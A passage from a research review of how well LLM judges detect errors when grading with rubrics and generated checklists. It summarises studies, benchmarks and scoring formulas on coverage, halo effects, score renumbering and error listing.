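A study of a deployed system suggests that judges can notice faults their rubric doesn't mention. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's errors were natural, not injected. The judge's rubric covered whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice and personalised its replies. Human reviewers found 30 recurring faults, including 15 that matched no criterion, such as losing track of the customer's basket and mishandling order confirmations.

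The judge could also write a short note about any suspected bug. It did so in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described a problem with the basket or the confirmation step. It filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice, the loosest criterion on its list. The judge therefore noticed these faults, but the rubric led it to mislabel them.

These notes never caused a conversation to fail the company's quality check, because the company had never connected the judge's scores to it. The check only looked for crashes and applied a few fixed rules. The paper's headline detection figures, including zero in one batch, therefore measure that check more than the rubric. The paper doesn't report how many of the notes were correct, or how many faults the judge would have noticed without a rubric.

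FBI can't show whether a rubric narrows the judge's attention either, because its rubric condition also had a coarser scale and far fewer false alarms. A better test would plant the same unlisted error in answers and ask for one overall score on the same scale, with and without a rubric. Because the judge would choose the overall score freely, lower net detection with the rubric would be evidence of narrowed attention. Researchers could also tell the judge, in a third prompt, that the rubric is incomplete and that other errors count. This would show whether the judge had missed the errors or had noticed them but treated them as irrelevant.

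### Ways to catch unlisted errors

The simplest remedy is a catch-all criterion, such as "deduct marks for any other error". On paper this raises coverage to 1. In practice, the judge has to find the remaining errors without guidance, as in holistic scoring. If it detects them at a rate *h*, then

detection rate = *C* · *a* + (1 − *C*) · *h*.

With *C* = 0.6, *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.3, detection rises from 48% to 60%. False alarms will probably rise too, because the catch-all criterion lets the judge object to anything. None of these studies compares a rubric with and without a catch-all. The closest evidence is the ordering agent's bug notes, which suggest that a judge will use a catch-all if it has one.

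Penalty criteria instead deduct marks for particular errors. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal answers, proposes that examiners define "cardinal errors" in advance, but does not test the idea. Li and colleagues suggest that point deductions made their role-play rubric harder to exploit than their creative-writing one, but the two rubrics also differed in task, scoring threshold and method of attack. Both reasoning models were still vulnerable in role-play. Like other criteria, penalty criteria can also miss errors, because examiners can only list the ones they think of.

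A developer could also ask for a separate overall score and treat an answer as flawed if either score falls. None of these studies tests this, but the added false alarms could outweigh the added detections. Suppose the rubric detects 48% of errors with 5% false alarms, and the overall score detects 30% with 20% false alarms. If the two are independent, together they detect 64% of errors with 24% false alarms. Detection minus false alarms is then about 40 points, compared with 43 for the rubric alone. A noisy second score is therefore more useful for choosing which answers a person should check than for deducting marks automatically. The overall score should probably come from a separate request, since a judge that has just filled in a rubric may repeat its verdict.

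Of the four remedies, question-specific criteria have the most evidence, though none of it comes from planting unlisted errors. Gupta and colleagues report a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench, a test of choosing between two answers, when a model writes new criteria for each question. *RubricArmor* (2026) improves a rubric by looking for defects that the rubric misses, and its rubrics outperformed ones written directly from the question on all nine test sets.

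*RubricCraft* compares two kinds of rubric, both written for each spreadsheet task. The simpler rubrics are generated from the task and the original spreadsheet, while RubricCraft's generator also sees what the correct solution changed. The errors were natural ones, made by three models attempting 259 tasks. The same judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 42.6% of the wrong spreadsheets with the simpler rubrics and 29.5% with RubricCraft's. It failed 2.6% of the correct ones with the simpler rubrics and none with RubricCraft's, so the improvement was not just due to strictness. Some of the improvement probably came from the correct solution, which gives the generator much the same information as a reference answer.

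Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried to fill gaps in the rubrics by comparing attempts from the three models. If two attempts differed in an important way that no criterion addressed, the system could add a criterion. This process changed 29 of the 259 rubrics. On 27 tasks with changed rubrics, coverage of the necessary corrections rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. However, the revised rubrics passed 61% of the wrong spreadsheets from one model, GPT-6 Astra, up from 11%. Part of the increase came from revisions that overrode mistakes in the reference solutions, so some of those spreadsheets may have been right. But some revisions made the rubric accept a mistake that comparing attempts could not reveal, because all three models had made it.

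## When a criterion does cover the error, does the judge apply it?

Judges often apply a criterion that covers the error, but not reliably. The strongest judges tested in spring 2026 check a single criterion about as accurately as trained people do. Some small judges do little better than chance, and many judges become less accurate when they check several criteria at once.

In the coverage formula, detection rate = *C* · *a*, *a* is the judge's accuracy when a criterion covers the error. The judge has to find the relevant passage, read the criterion as written, and deduct marks for the error. With the criterion "accurate arithmetic", a judge could pass Mira's flawed answer because it never redid the subtraction, because it rewarded clear working rather than correct working, or because it noticed the slip but gave full marks anyway. Most of the evidence comes from natural faults or altered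 rubrics rather than injected errors.

### Reversing the criterion or the answer

If a judge applies a criterion, reversing the criterion's meaning should usually reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations with answers by two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used Mistral-7B to rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite, and inspected the rewrites by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded each answer, unchanged, against both the original and reversed criteria.

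Reversing the criterion flipped the verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. When the verdict stayed the same, the judge had nearly always found both the criterion and its reverse unmet. It did so for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's, and found both met for only 0.8% of Gemma's and 3.1% of Llama's.

A judge can be correct to find both a criterion and its reverse unmet. Suppose one criterion requires the answer to recommend calling an ambulance, and its reverse requires the answer to advise against it. An answer that never mentions ambulances meets neither. The paper doesn't report how many reversals allowed both versions to be unmet, so the low flip rates may partly reflect what the answers left out.

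A second test by Bagaria and colleagues comes closer to error injection. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. Mistral-7B wrote the violating answer from scratch, so the two answers could also differ in other ways. The table shows the judge's verdicts on 493 pairs.

| Verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Fails only the violating answer, as it should | 37.7% |
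| Fails only the satisfying answer | 17.8% |
| Fails both | 22.7% |
| Passes both | 21.7% |

The judge marked 60% of the violating answers and 41% of the satisfying ones as failing, a net detection of 20 points. A judge choosing pass or fail at random would put about a quarter of the pairs in each row.

Some of the mistakes may be Mistral's, since a small model can easily write an answer that doesn't meet a clinician's criterion when it is supposed to. Bagaria and colleagues accept that faulty answers may have contributed despite their manual check. They also sampled the judge's replies with some randomness and report no repeated gradings, so chance accounts for some of the flips. The tests are a reason for caution about small judges but provide little evidence about large ones.

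The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion's wording alone, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and their wording may reveal which.

### How accurate are judges on single criteria?

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, measured judges' accuracy on 3,486 criteria, each paired with a model's answer to an instruction. The faults in the answers occurred naturally and were not injected. To find difficult cases, they had four judges grade answers against whole lists of criteria, and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The judges then graded each of these criteria on its own. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the easy set. If not, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the judges'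 arguments, and the criterion went into the hard set if both models reached the same verdict.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83% |
| o3 | not tested | 85% |

GPT-4o's 56% is close to guessing, but the cases were chosen because judges disagreed about them, so the score doesn't measure ordinary grading. The top scores may also be near the highest possible, because some labels may be wrong. When people checked 160 of the labels across both sets, they agreed with 85%. If the other 15% are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only about 85%. o3's score is particularly hard to interpret because o3 helped decide the labels.

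Pan and colleagues compared four judges by type of criterion. Most had trouble with format and structure, staying on topic, keeping to a role, completing the task, and general demands for quality. Some of these criteria are vague, but format is not, and the researchers suggest that a program might check it better. The judges also had individual weaknesses. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about order, compared with 95% for gpt-oss-120b. In FBI, the related GPT-4-Turbo also missed most violations of a required order, even with a reference answer.

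*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested newer judges on longer material. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 criteria that people labelled as met or unmet. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). The other 843 concern the full records of coding agents, which average about 49,000 tokens. The faults were again natural rather than injected.

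| Judge | Balanced accuracy, research reports | Balanced accuracy, coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best scores correspond to a net detection of about 89 points on research reports and 79 on coding records. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from settling disagreements between the same annotators. The coding figures are not precise to the decimal places reported, since only 145 coding criteria were unmet.

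One criterion required the coding agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had also written in English. The judge had found the relevant text but replaced the criterion with the more common rule of matching the user's language. GPT-5.4 made a different mistake on a criterion that required the agent to merge similar software tests. It recognized that the agent had merged some tests, but it overlooked the repetitive ones that remained.

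Judges also invented requirements, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with the answer about GitHub's filters. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, the three judges' mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. A second judge from another company could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, but someone would still have to settle their disagreements.

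Asking the same judge again helps less. If it gives the right verdict with probability *p* each time, independently, a majority of three votes is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises a 0.7 chance of a correct verdict to 0.78 but lowers a 0.3 chance to 0.22, so voting corrects occasional slips but makes consistent misreadings worse. GPT-OSS-120B usually misjudged about a fifth of the coding criteria. On these, it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote and never with nine.

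### Several criteria in one call

Developers often save money by asking for verdicts on all the criteria in a single call. Pan and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 gave reasons before its verdicts, its balanced accuracy was 82% with a separate call for each criterion and 70% with one call for the whole list. Without reasons, the figures were 75% and 63%. The comparison is biased towards separate calls, though, because the researchers had selected criteria on which judges disagreed when they graded whole lists.

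RuVerBench wasn't built that way, and there the effect of grouping criteria on accuracy depended on the material. On research reports, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, mostly by small amounts. On coding records, every judge tested was less accurate when it had four or five criteria to check at once, often by more than 15 points. These tests used only a fifth of the benchmark, which would include about 30 unmet coding criteria, but losses this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. A possible reason is that a judge with five criteria has to search a very long record for five kinds of evidence at once.

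Grouping criteria can also produce a halo effect, in which the judge's general impression of an answer influences every sub-score. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 5 on each of five criteria until an injected error lowers its accuracy to 2. Its total should fall from 25 to 22. A judge showing the halo effect might give each criterion a mark halfway between the one it deserves and the average of 4.4. Accuracy then gets 3.2 and the others get 4.7 each, which still adds up to 22. But if the judge can give only whole numbers, these marks round to 3 and 5, the total becomes 23, and a third of the deduction is lost. The loss can be greater if the judge's general impression comes from fluent writing and barely reflects the error.

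*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this halo effect in essay scoring. Good writers tend to do well on everything, so sub-scores can correlate even without a halo. To account for this, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then correlated what was left over. On practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, scoring each of the five dimensions in a separate call reduced the median leftover correlation across six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six.

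Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the pre-registered experiments. Separate calls have separate random errors, which could lower the correlation even if the judge paid no more attention to each dimension. The audit did not measure whether separate calls detected more errors.

The halo effect does not seem to be worse in models than in people, either. When Sunkavalli compared judges and trained human raters on the same essays and criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli still regards the question as unresolved because the result depends heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. An initial comparison suggested that models might show more halo, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups.

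### Renumbering the score levels

A judge that follows its rubric should give the same assessment whether the top level is called 5 or 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers and keeping the criteria the same, then converting the new scores back with the formula 6 − score. Some disagreement is normal even when nothing changes, so they also ran the original version twice and calculated

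excess disagreement = agreement between identical runs − agreement after reversal.

The table gives examples from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries.

| Judge | Agreement between identical runs | Agreement after reversal | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

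The excess was above 2 points in 30 of 35 cases across seven judges and five test sets. These judges seem to associate high numbers with good answers regardless of the rubric. This tendency matches the rubric when 5 means excellent, so it may do no harm there. It is more worrying when a high number means something bad, as on a scale of error severity.

On SummEval, renumbering had the smallest effect on factual consistency scores for six of the seven judges, and a larger effect on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a claim against a source. If they are right, renumbering should matter less for planted factual errors than for planted incoherence.

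One proposed method scores each answer twice, once with the normal numbering and once with it reversed, and averages the results. This often improved accuracy over a single run. On JudgeBench, where each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, Gemma's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.4%. But averaging two runs can help even if both use the same numbering. In 20 comparisons with the same number of runs, combining normal and reversed numbering never clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed ones. Normal numbering isn't always better than reversed, either. On RewardBench, Gemma was about 2.7 points more accurate with two reversed runs than with two normal ones.

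### Making the judge cite evidence

A judge that has to quote a passage for each verdict can less easily rely on a general impression. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built this requirement into RULERS, a procedure described in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. A model first turns the human rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for every answer. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence, and a program checks where possible that the evidence is valid. A statistical model trained on 200 human-scored examples then converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

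On ASAP 2.0, a set of student essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Llama 3.1 8B improved more, from 0.20 to 0.68. The results were less consistent on summaries, where a simpler checklist method did better with both Llama judges.

Converting scores to the human scale probably explains part of the improvement, since the methods in the main comparison did not include this step. In Sunkavalli's audit, adjusting the scores with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 154 on a 1,000-point scale, without changing how the judges read the essays. Hong and colleagues report that their control experiments show calibration is not the whole explanation. Calibration also cannot separate a flawed answer from its clean version if the judge gives both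 the same marks.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores, not error detection, and RULERS could lose an error even after the judge has noticed it. The procedure averages the marks for all the items under a trait, such as organisation, and rounds the result. If a trait has *n* items and a scale from *L* to *U*, changing one item from clearly present to absent lowers the trait score before rounding by

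(*U* − *L*) / *n*.

With twelve items and a scale from 1 to 6, failing one item lowers the score by 0.42 points, so a perfect 6 becomes 5.58 and rounds back to 6.

Checking that the judge's quotations appear in the answer doesn't show that the judge understood them either. A judge could quote "50 − 24 = 36" as evidence that Mira's arithmetic is accurate, and the quotation would pass the check. Requiring quotations should work better against invented evidence, because a judge that claims an essay discusses a counterargument has to point to one.

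## Do generated checklists catch more errors than a single overall score?

Generated checklists often catch more errors than a single overall score, but they also fail more good answers. In the closest comparison, a ten-question checklist caught 7 to 8 percentage points more errors than an overall verdict on each of two test sets, but net detection fell on both. The outcome depends on who writes the questions and on the rule that turns the judge's answers into a score.

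Few of these experiments planted errors. Most measured how often a judge preferred the better of two answers whose faults had occurred naturally.

### From a task to a score

TICK, which Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example of the method. A model reads the task and writes yes/no questions about it, a judge answers them for a given response, and the score is the share of yes answers. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, present a software library that reproduces TICK and nine other methods as variations on three steps:

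1. A model writes the questions. The prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tells it to identify the task's constraints, outline what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, and then write four to seven questions.
2. An optional second pass merges duplicates and removes questions that a model can't reliably check.
3. The judge answers the questions, all in one call or one at a time, and a program combines the answers.

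A checklist's score is usually the same weighted sum as for a rubric, divided by the total weight, with each yes counting as 1 and each no as 0. When the weights are equal, the score is the pass rate, which is the share of questions that get a yes.

### One wrong day among ten questions

Suppose a landlord asks for a notice saying that the water will be off on Thursday morning, and the notice says Tuesday. The judge uses a checklist of ten questions, with one about whether the day is right and nine about matters such as the hours, tone and length. It answers no to the question about the day and yes to the rest, so the notice scores 0.9, even though it would mislead residents about when they will have no water.

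Converting checklist results to a five-point score can hide the error. Zhou and Tan use the formula 4 × pass rate + 1, which gives the notice 4.6, or 5 after rounding. The judge's prompt in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) defines a 4 as a good response that meets most of the checklist, so the notice would count as good.

A drop from 1.0 to 0.9 still counts as detecting the error if a researcher compares the notice with its clean version. The drop matters less to a developer who accepts anything above 0.8 or ranks answers against each other. A notice that gives the right day but omits the reason for the work and the contact number might score 0.8, and would rank below the one that scored 0.9 with the wrong day.

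Giving the question about the day a larger weight helps, but the notice scores below one half only if that question outweighs the other nine combined. It is simpler to make the question must-pass, so that a no fails the notice regardless of the other answers. The next table compares three rules, assuming that the judge always notices the wrong day but has an independent 5% chance of wrongly answering no to each requirement the notice meets.

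| Rule for passing | Wrong-day notices failed | Good notices failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% yes | 7% | 1% |
| Yes to every question | 100% | 40% |
| Yes to the day, and at least 80% overall | 100% | 6% |

If a notice must pass every question on the checklist, the error is caught, but two in five good notices also fail. Requiring a pass only on the question about the day still catches the error and fails far fewer good notices, but someone has to know beforehand which errors are fatal.

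A program should apply the must-pass rule, because judges tend to trade requirements off against other qualities. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task whose criteria required a complete replacement for a function. The judge wrote that one answer failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

Some checks don't need a model. In Ghafouri's test with injected clinical faults, a program that checked each step against fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The program also flagged 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result it needed to justify that decision.

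### More questions, more false alarms

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares a free-form verdict with checklists of three, six and ten questions. The questions were generic, so the comparison does not test checklists written for each task. SummEdits contains summaries that a model edited and people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source, so it is close to a test with injected errors. RAGTruth contains errors that models made naturally when answering from supplied documents. Net detection is in percentage points.

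| Test set and method | Errors caught | Good answers failed | Net detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, free-form | 76.0% | 8.9% | 67 |
| SummEdits, 3 questions | 77.4% | 13.7% | 64 |
| SummEdits, 6 questions | 80.8% | 20.5% | 60 |
| SummEdits, 10 questions | 83.6% | 23.3% | 60 |
| RAGTruth, free-form | 88.1% | 19.4% | 69 |
| RAGTruth, 3 questions | 92.5% | 22.5% | 70 |
| RAGTruth, 6 questions | 96.2% | 44.4% | 52 |
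| RAGTruth, 10 questions | 95.0% | 58.8% | 36 |

On RAGTruth, ten questions failed more than half of the good answers. The paper blames the rule for combining verdicts: a judge that reads the same requirements as a paragraph does not let one borderline inference fail an otherwise faithful answer. If a single no fails the answer and the judge wrongly says no with probability *f*, a checklist of *n* questions fails a share

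1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

of good answers. With *f* = 8.5%, that gives 23%, 41% and 59% for three, six and ten questions, close to the RAGTruth figures. The effect is smaller on SummEdits, which the paper attributes to generic questions rarely demanding anything that a consistent summary lacks.

A developer who tests a checklist mostly on flawed answers could easily miss this problem. On another of the paper's test sets, a generated checklist had a balanced accuracy of 52%, about the level of guessing. But because it failed almost every answer, its plain accuracy was higher than a hand-written checklist's whenever more than 80% of the test answers were flawed.

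### What the question writer gets to see

The information given to the model that writes the checklist affects which errors its questions can expose. For the flawed answer that says Mira gets £36 in change instead of £26, the questions might look like this.

| The writer sees | Possible question | Verdict on "£36" |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | Does the answer state an amount in pounds? | Yes |
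| A reference answer | Does the answer say that Mira gets £26? | No |
| Two candidate answers, £26 and £36 | Is 24 correctly subtracted from 50? | No, if the judge redoes the sum |

A question based on the reference puts the correct answer into the checklist, so it has the same benefits and risks as the reference itself. Candidate answers show the checklist writer where responses differ, but not which one is right.

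In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information available to the checklist writer matters. They call their yes/no criteria rubrics, but the criteria work as checklists. The table shows how often judges picked the better of two answers on two benchmarks, neither of which contains injected errors. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, while PPE records people's preferences between chatbot replies.

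| Source of the questions | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Task only | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Task and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| The same, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Checklist questions written from the task alone lowered both judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points on both tests. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may be part of the reason, because two answers to a maths problem can both show their working and state a result, and so get the same score even when one result is wrong.

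Sample answers eliminated the drop in accuracy for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, but in the other three cases accuracy recovered only to slightly below the level without questions. Refinement then raised it above that level in all four cases. Refinement splits any question that more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy, because such a question does little to distinguish between answers. It also removes duplicates and questions that favour answers from Llama 3 8B, a weaker model, over those from GPT-4o.

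Some of the improvement probably came from a stronger model's solutions. GPT-4o wrote half of the sample answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other half. GPT-4o's accuracy after refinement was 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone and 62.3% with only its own. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing different styles of reasoning. Gemini's answers may also have served as unofficial reference answers by revealing solutions that GPT-4o could not find.

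Refinement also gives less weight to questions that tend to get the same answer. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, which falls as the questions' combined signal grows relative to their noise. If all *n* questions are equally informative and each pair of them has correlation *ρ*, their formula implies that they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With *ρ* = 0.2, ten questions are worth 3.6 and no number of them is worth more than five. The calculation assumes that every question favours the better answer on average, which is a poor fit for an injected error, since most of the questions have nothing to do with it.

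Letting a model see candidate answers when it writes a checklist doesn't always help. Zhou and Tan had GPT-5 score 100 pairs of answers from RewardBench using checklists written by GPT-5 mini. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs with TICK's method, which uses the task alone, and in 70 with a method that contrasts good and bad candidates. They didn't test a judge without a checklist. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), checklists based on candidates were slightly better as a training signal, raising scores by 2 to 3% on two of three tests of instruction following. This is only weak evidence of how many errors they detected.

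### People write better questions than models do

RubricBench compares judges with no criteria, with their own criteria and with criteria written by people. Its 1,147 pairs of answers come from existing test sets, and the selection favoured pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or hid faulty reasoning. The faults were natural, not injected. For the human criteria, annotators wrote two to ten yes/no questions per task without seeing the answers. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven judges.

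| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The paper's "27%" is the gap, in percentage points, between judges' accuracy with human criteria and with self-written criteria. For individual judges, the gap ranges from 22 to 28 points and averages about 26. The improvement over using no criteria is larger than this gap for human criteria and much smaller for self-written ones. Self-written criteria raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 19 points but raised the other six judges' accuracy by only 2 to 7.

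This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, who found that questions written from the task alone did harm. The choice of pairs may explain the difference. Many of RubricBench's worse answers look better than they are, so even a mediocre checklist can help by directing the judge back to the task's requirements. In JudgeBench, the judge has to determine which answer is correct, and a checklist that never tests correctness doesn't help with that.

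Generated criteria mostly failed to match the human ones. TICK's checklists covered 26% of the human criteria, and 74% of their questions matched none. The best of the five methods, CheckEval, covered 54%, perhaps because it starts from broad criteria chosen by people. Generating more criteria didn't improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four sampled sets and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 75.4% with only two human questions per task and 58.0% with its own full checklist.

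In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written questions checked whether the answer pointed out the missing rate and asked for it. The generated questions checked the arithmetic, so the judge accepted an answer that made up a rate of 3% and rejected one that asked the user for the rate. Injecting an unjustified assumption like this could therefore raise a checklist score.

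### Should every answer get a checklist?

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges do better when they use checklists only in doubtful cases. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, including with TICK's prompt. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared 885 pairs from LLMBar, some designed to mislead judges, and directly scored 250 answers that people had rated from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't inject errors into either set.

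Each judge first assessed every item ten times without a checklist. In the selective condition, it then used a checklist only for items on which those assessments disagreed by more than a set amount. Selective use significantly improved pairwise accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, including all six for GPT-4o, but four judges never improved significantly. In direct scoring, no combination produced a significant improvement.

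Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist in pairwise comparison, but none did in direct scoring. *Judge Anything* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for judges that handle images and video as well as text. Checklists generally improved their direct scoring but did not help with pairwise comparison and sometimes made it worse. Checklists could also cause false alarms. For example, a checklist about harmful content led Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat a picture of a gun as harmful in itself.

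No single way of writing the questions was best for every judge. In both tests, GPT-4o did best when the questions were written with possible answers in mind, such as whether a response simplifies a derivative to 4*x* + 5. A judge can use these questions to catch a wrong result that it would miss with a vaguer question. But the model writing the questions has to solve the problem first, and if it makes a mistake, the checklist will lead the judge to reject correct answers, just as a wrong reference does.

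Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist questions one at a time to see which ones moved a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, further from human scores. In the checklists that made the judge worse, about 40% of the questions did so. The researchers read 204 of the most harmful questions and considered 87% of them reasonable. Of these reasonable questions, 77% overlapped with human-written criteria.

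They suspect that the human scores were inconsistent, and the raters' scores did correlate only weakly, at 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. A 7B model may also have misapplied good questions. In either case, agreement with human scores is a poor way to choose questions for detecting errors, because a question that exposes a mistake the raters overlooked would count as harmful.

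### Item-by-item judging can miss what is absent

A checklist can also come from the answer being graded. The judge splits the answer into claims and checks each one. This should expose false claims, but the checklist has no item for anything the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this method with a holistic judge whose rubric named correctness and completeness, and with a judge that split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. All the judges had a reference.

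ASQA is a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers. Zhang made incomplete answers to them by keeping only half of the required points, without adding false statements. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge recognised as incomplete.

| Judge | Claims from the answer | Holistic rubric | Claims from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
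| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 74.5% |

Strictness doesn't explain these differences, because every method accepted at least 94% of the complete answers. But those answers were exact copies of the reference, which makes false alarms unusually easy to avoid. In a smaller test with Opus, telling the judge to consider completeness while it checked the answer's claims didn't close the gap.

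The holistic rubric lost its advantage on false statements. On common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA dataset, checking the answer's claims individually was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than using the rubric across four judges, though the difference was significant for only two. Zhang suggests that checking each claim helps a judge notice contradictions. The method is therefore better suited to injected falsehoods than to injected omissions.

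Working from the reference was the best way to find omissions, but it can count harmless ones as errors. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote answers to ASQA questions, judges using this method accepted only 16 to 38% of the full answers. Some of those answers were incomplete, but others may have left out details that few readers would miss. When Zhang labelled ten of the answers that had been cut in half, nine seemed acceptable.

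## Does it help to have the judge list errors before it scores?

Listing errors first probably helps some judges, but most of the evidence comes from natural errors in translations, not injected ones. In 2023, several models ranked translation systems much more accurately when they marked errors than when they only gave a score, but they improved far less at grading single sentences. Judges also list errors that aren't there. To reduce these false reports, there is better evidence for checking each listed error in a second step than for telling the judge that it may report none.

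The method addresses a problem that Doddapaneni and colleagues noticed in FBI, where some judges mentioned an error in their explanation but still gave the flawed answer the same score as the clean one. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each explanation from the cases with equal scores reported a mistake. Counting those that did as detections improved the results only slightly, so the explanations seem to have omitted most of the missed errors too. Even this improvement may be overstated, because the question covered any mistake, not just the injected one, and some of the extra detections may have been errors that the judge invented.

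To help much, error listing would therefore have to make judges find more errors, not just deduct marks for the ones they already mention. This is plausible, because a judge that must list every error is probably less likely to leave out those it would treat as trivial than a judge that only explains its score.

### How a list becomes a score

The usual way to turn a list into a score comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for human assessment of translations. Professional annotators mark the words that contain an error and give each error a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. They don't give an overall score, because asking people for a single number can lead to rushed and noisy judgements, as Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Devil is in the Errors*. A formula calculates the score instead. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in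 *MQM-APE*, use this version for model judges:

score = max(−25, −25*c* − 5*M* − *m*),

where *c*, *M* and *m* are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors.

Suppose a German notice says the water will be off on Thursday morning, and the English translation reads, "On Tuesday in the morning, the water will be turned off." The judge might list two errors.

| Marked words | Type | Severity | Penalty |
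|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "in the morning" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |

The score is −5 − 1 = −6. With the right day it would be −1, so the wrong day lowers the score by five points, however good the rest of the notice is. On a ten-question checklist with equal weights, the same mistake lowers the score by only a tenth of the maximum.

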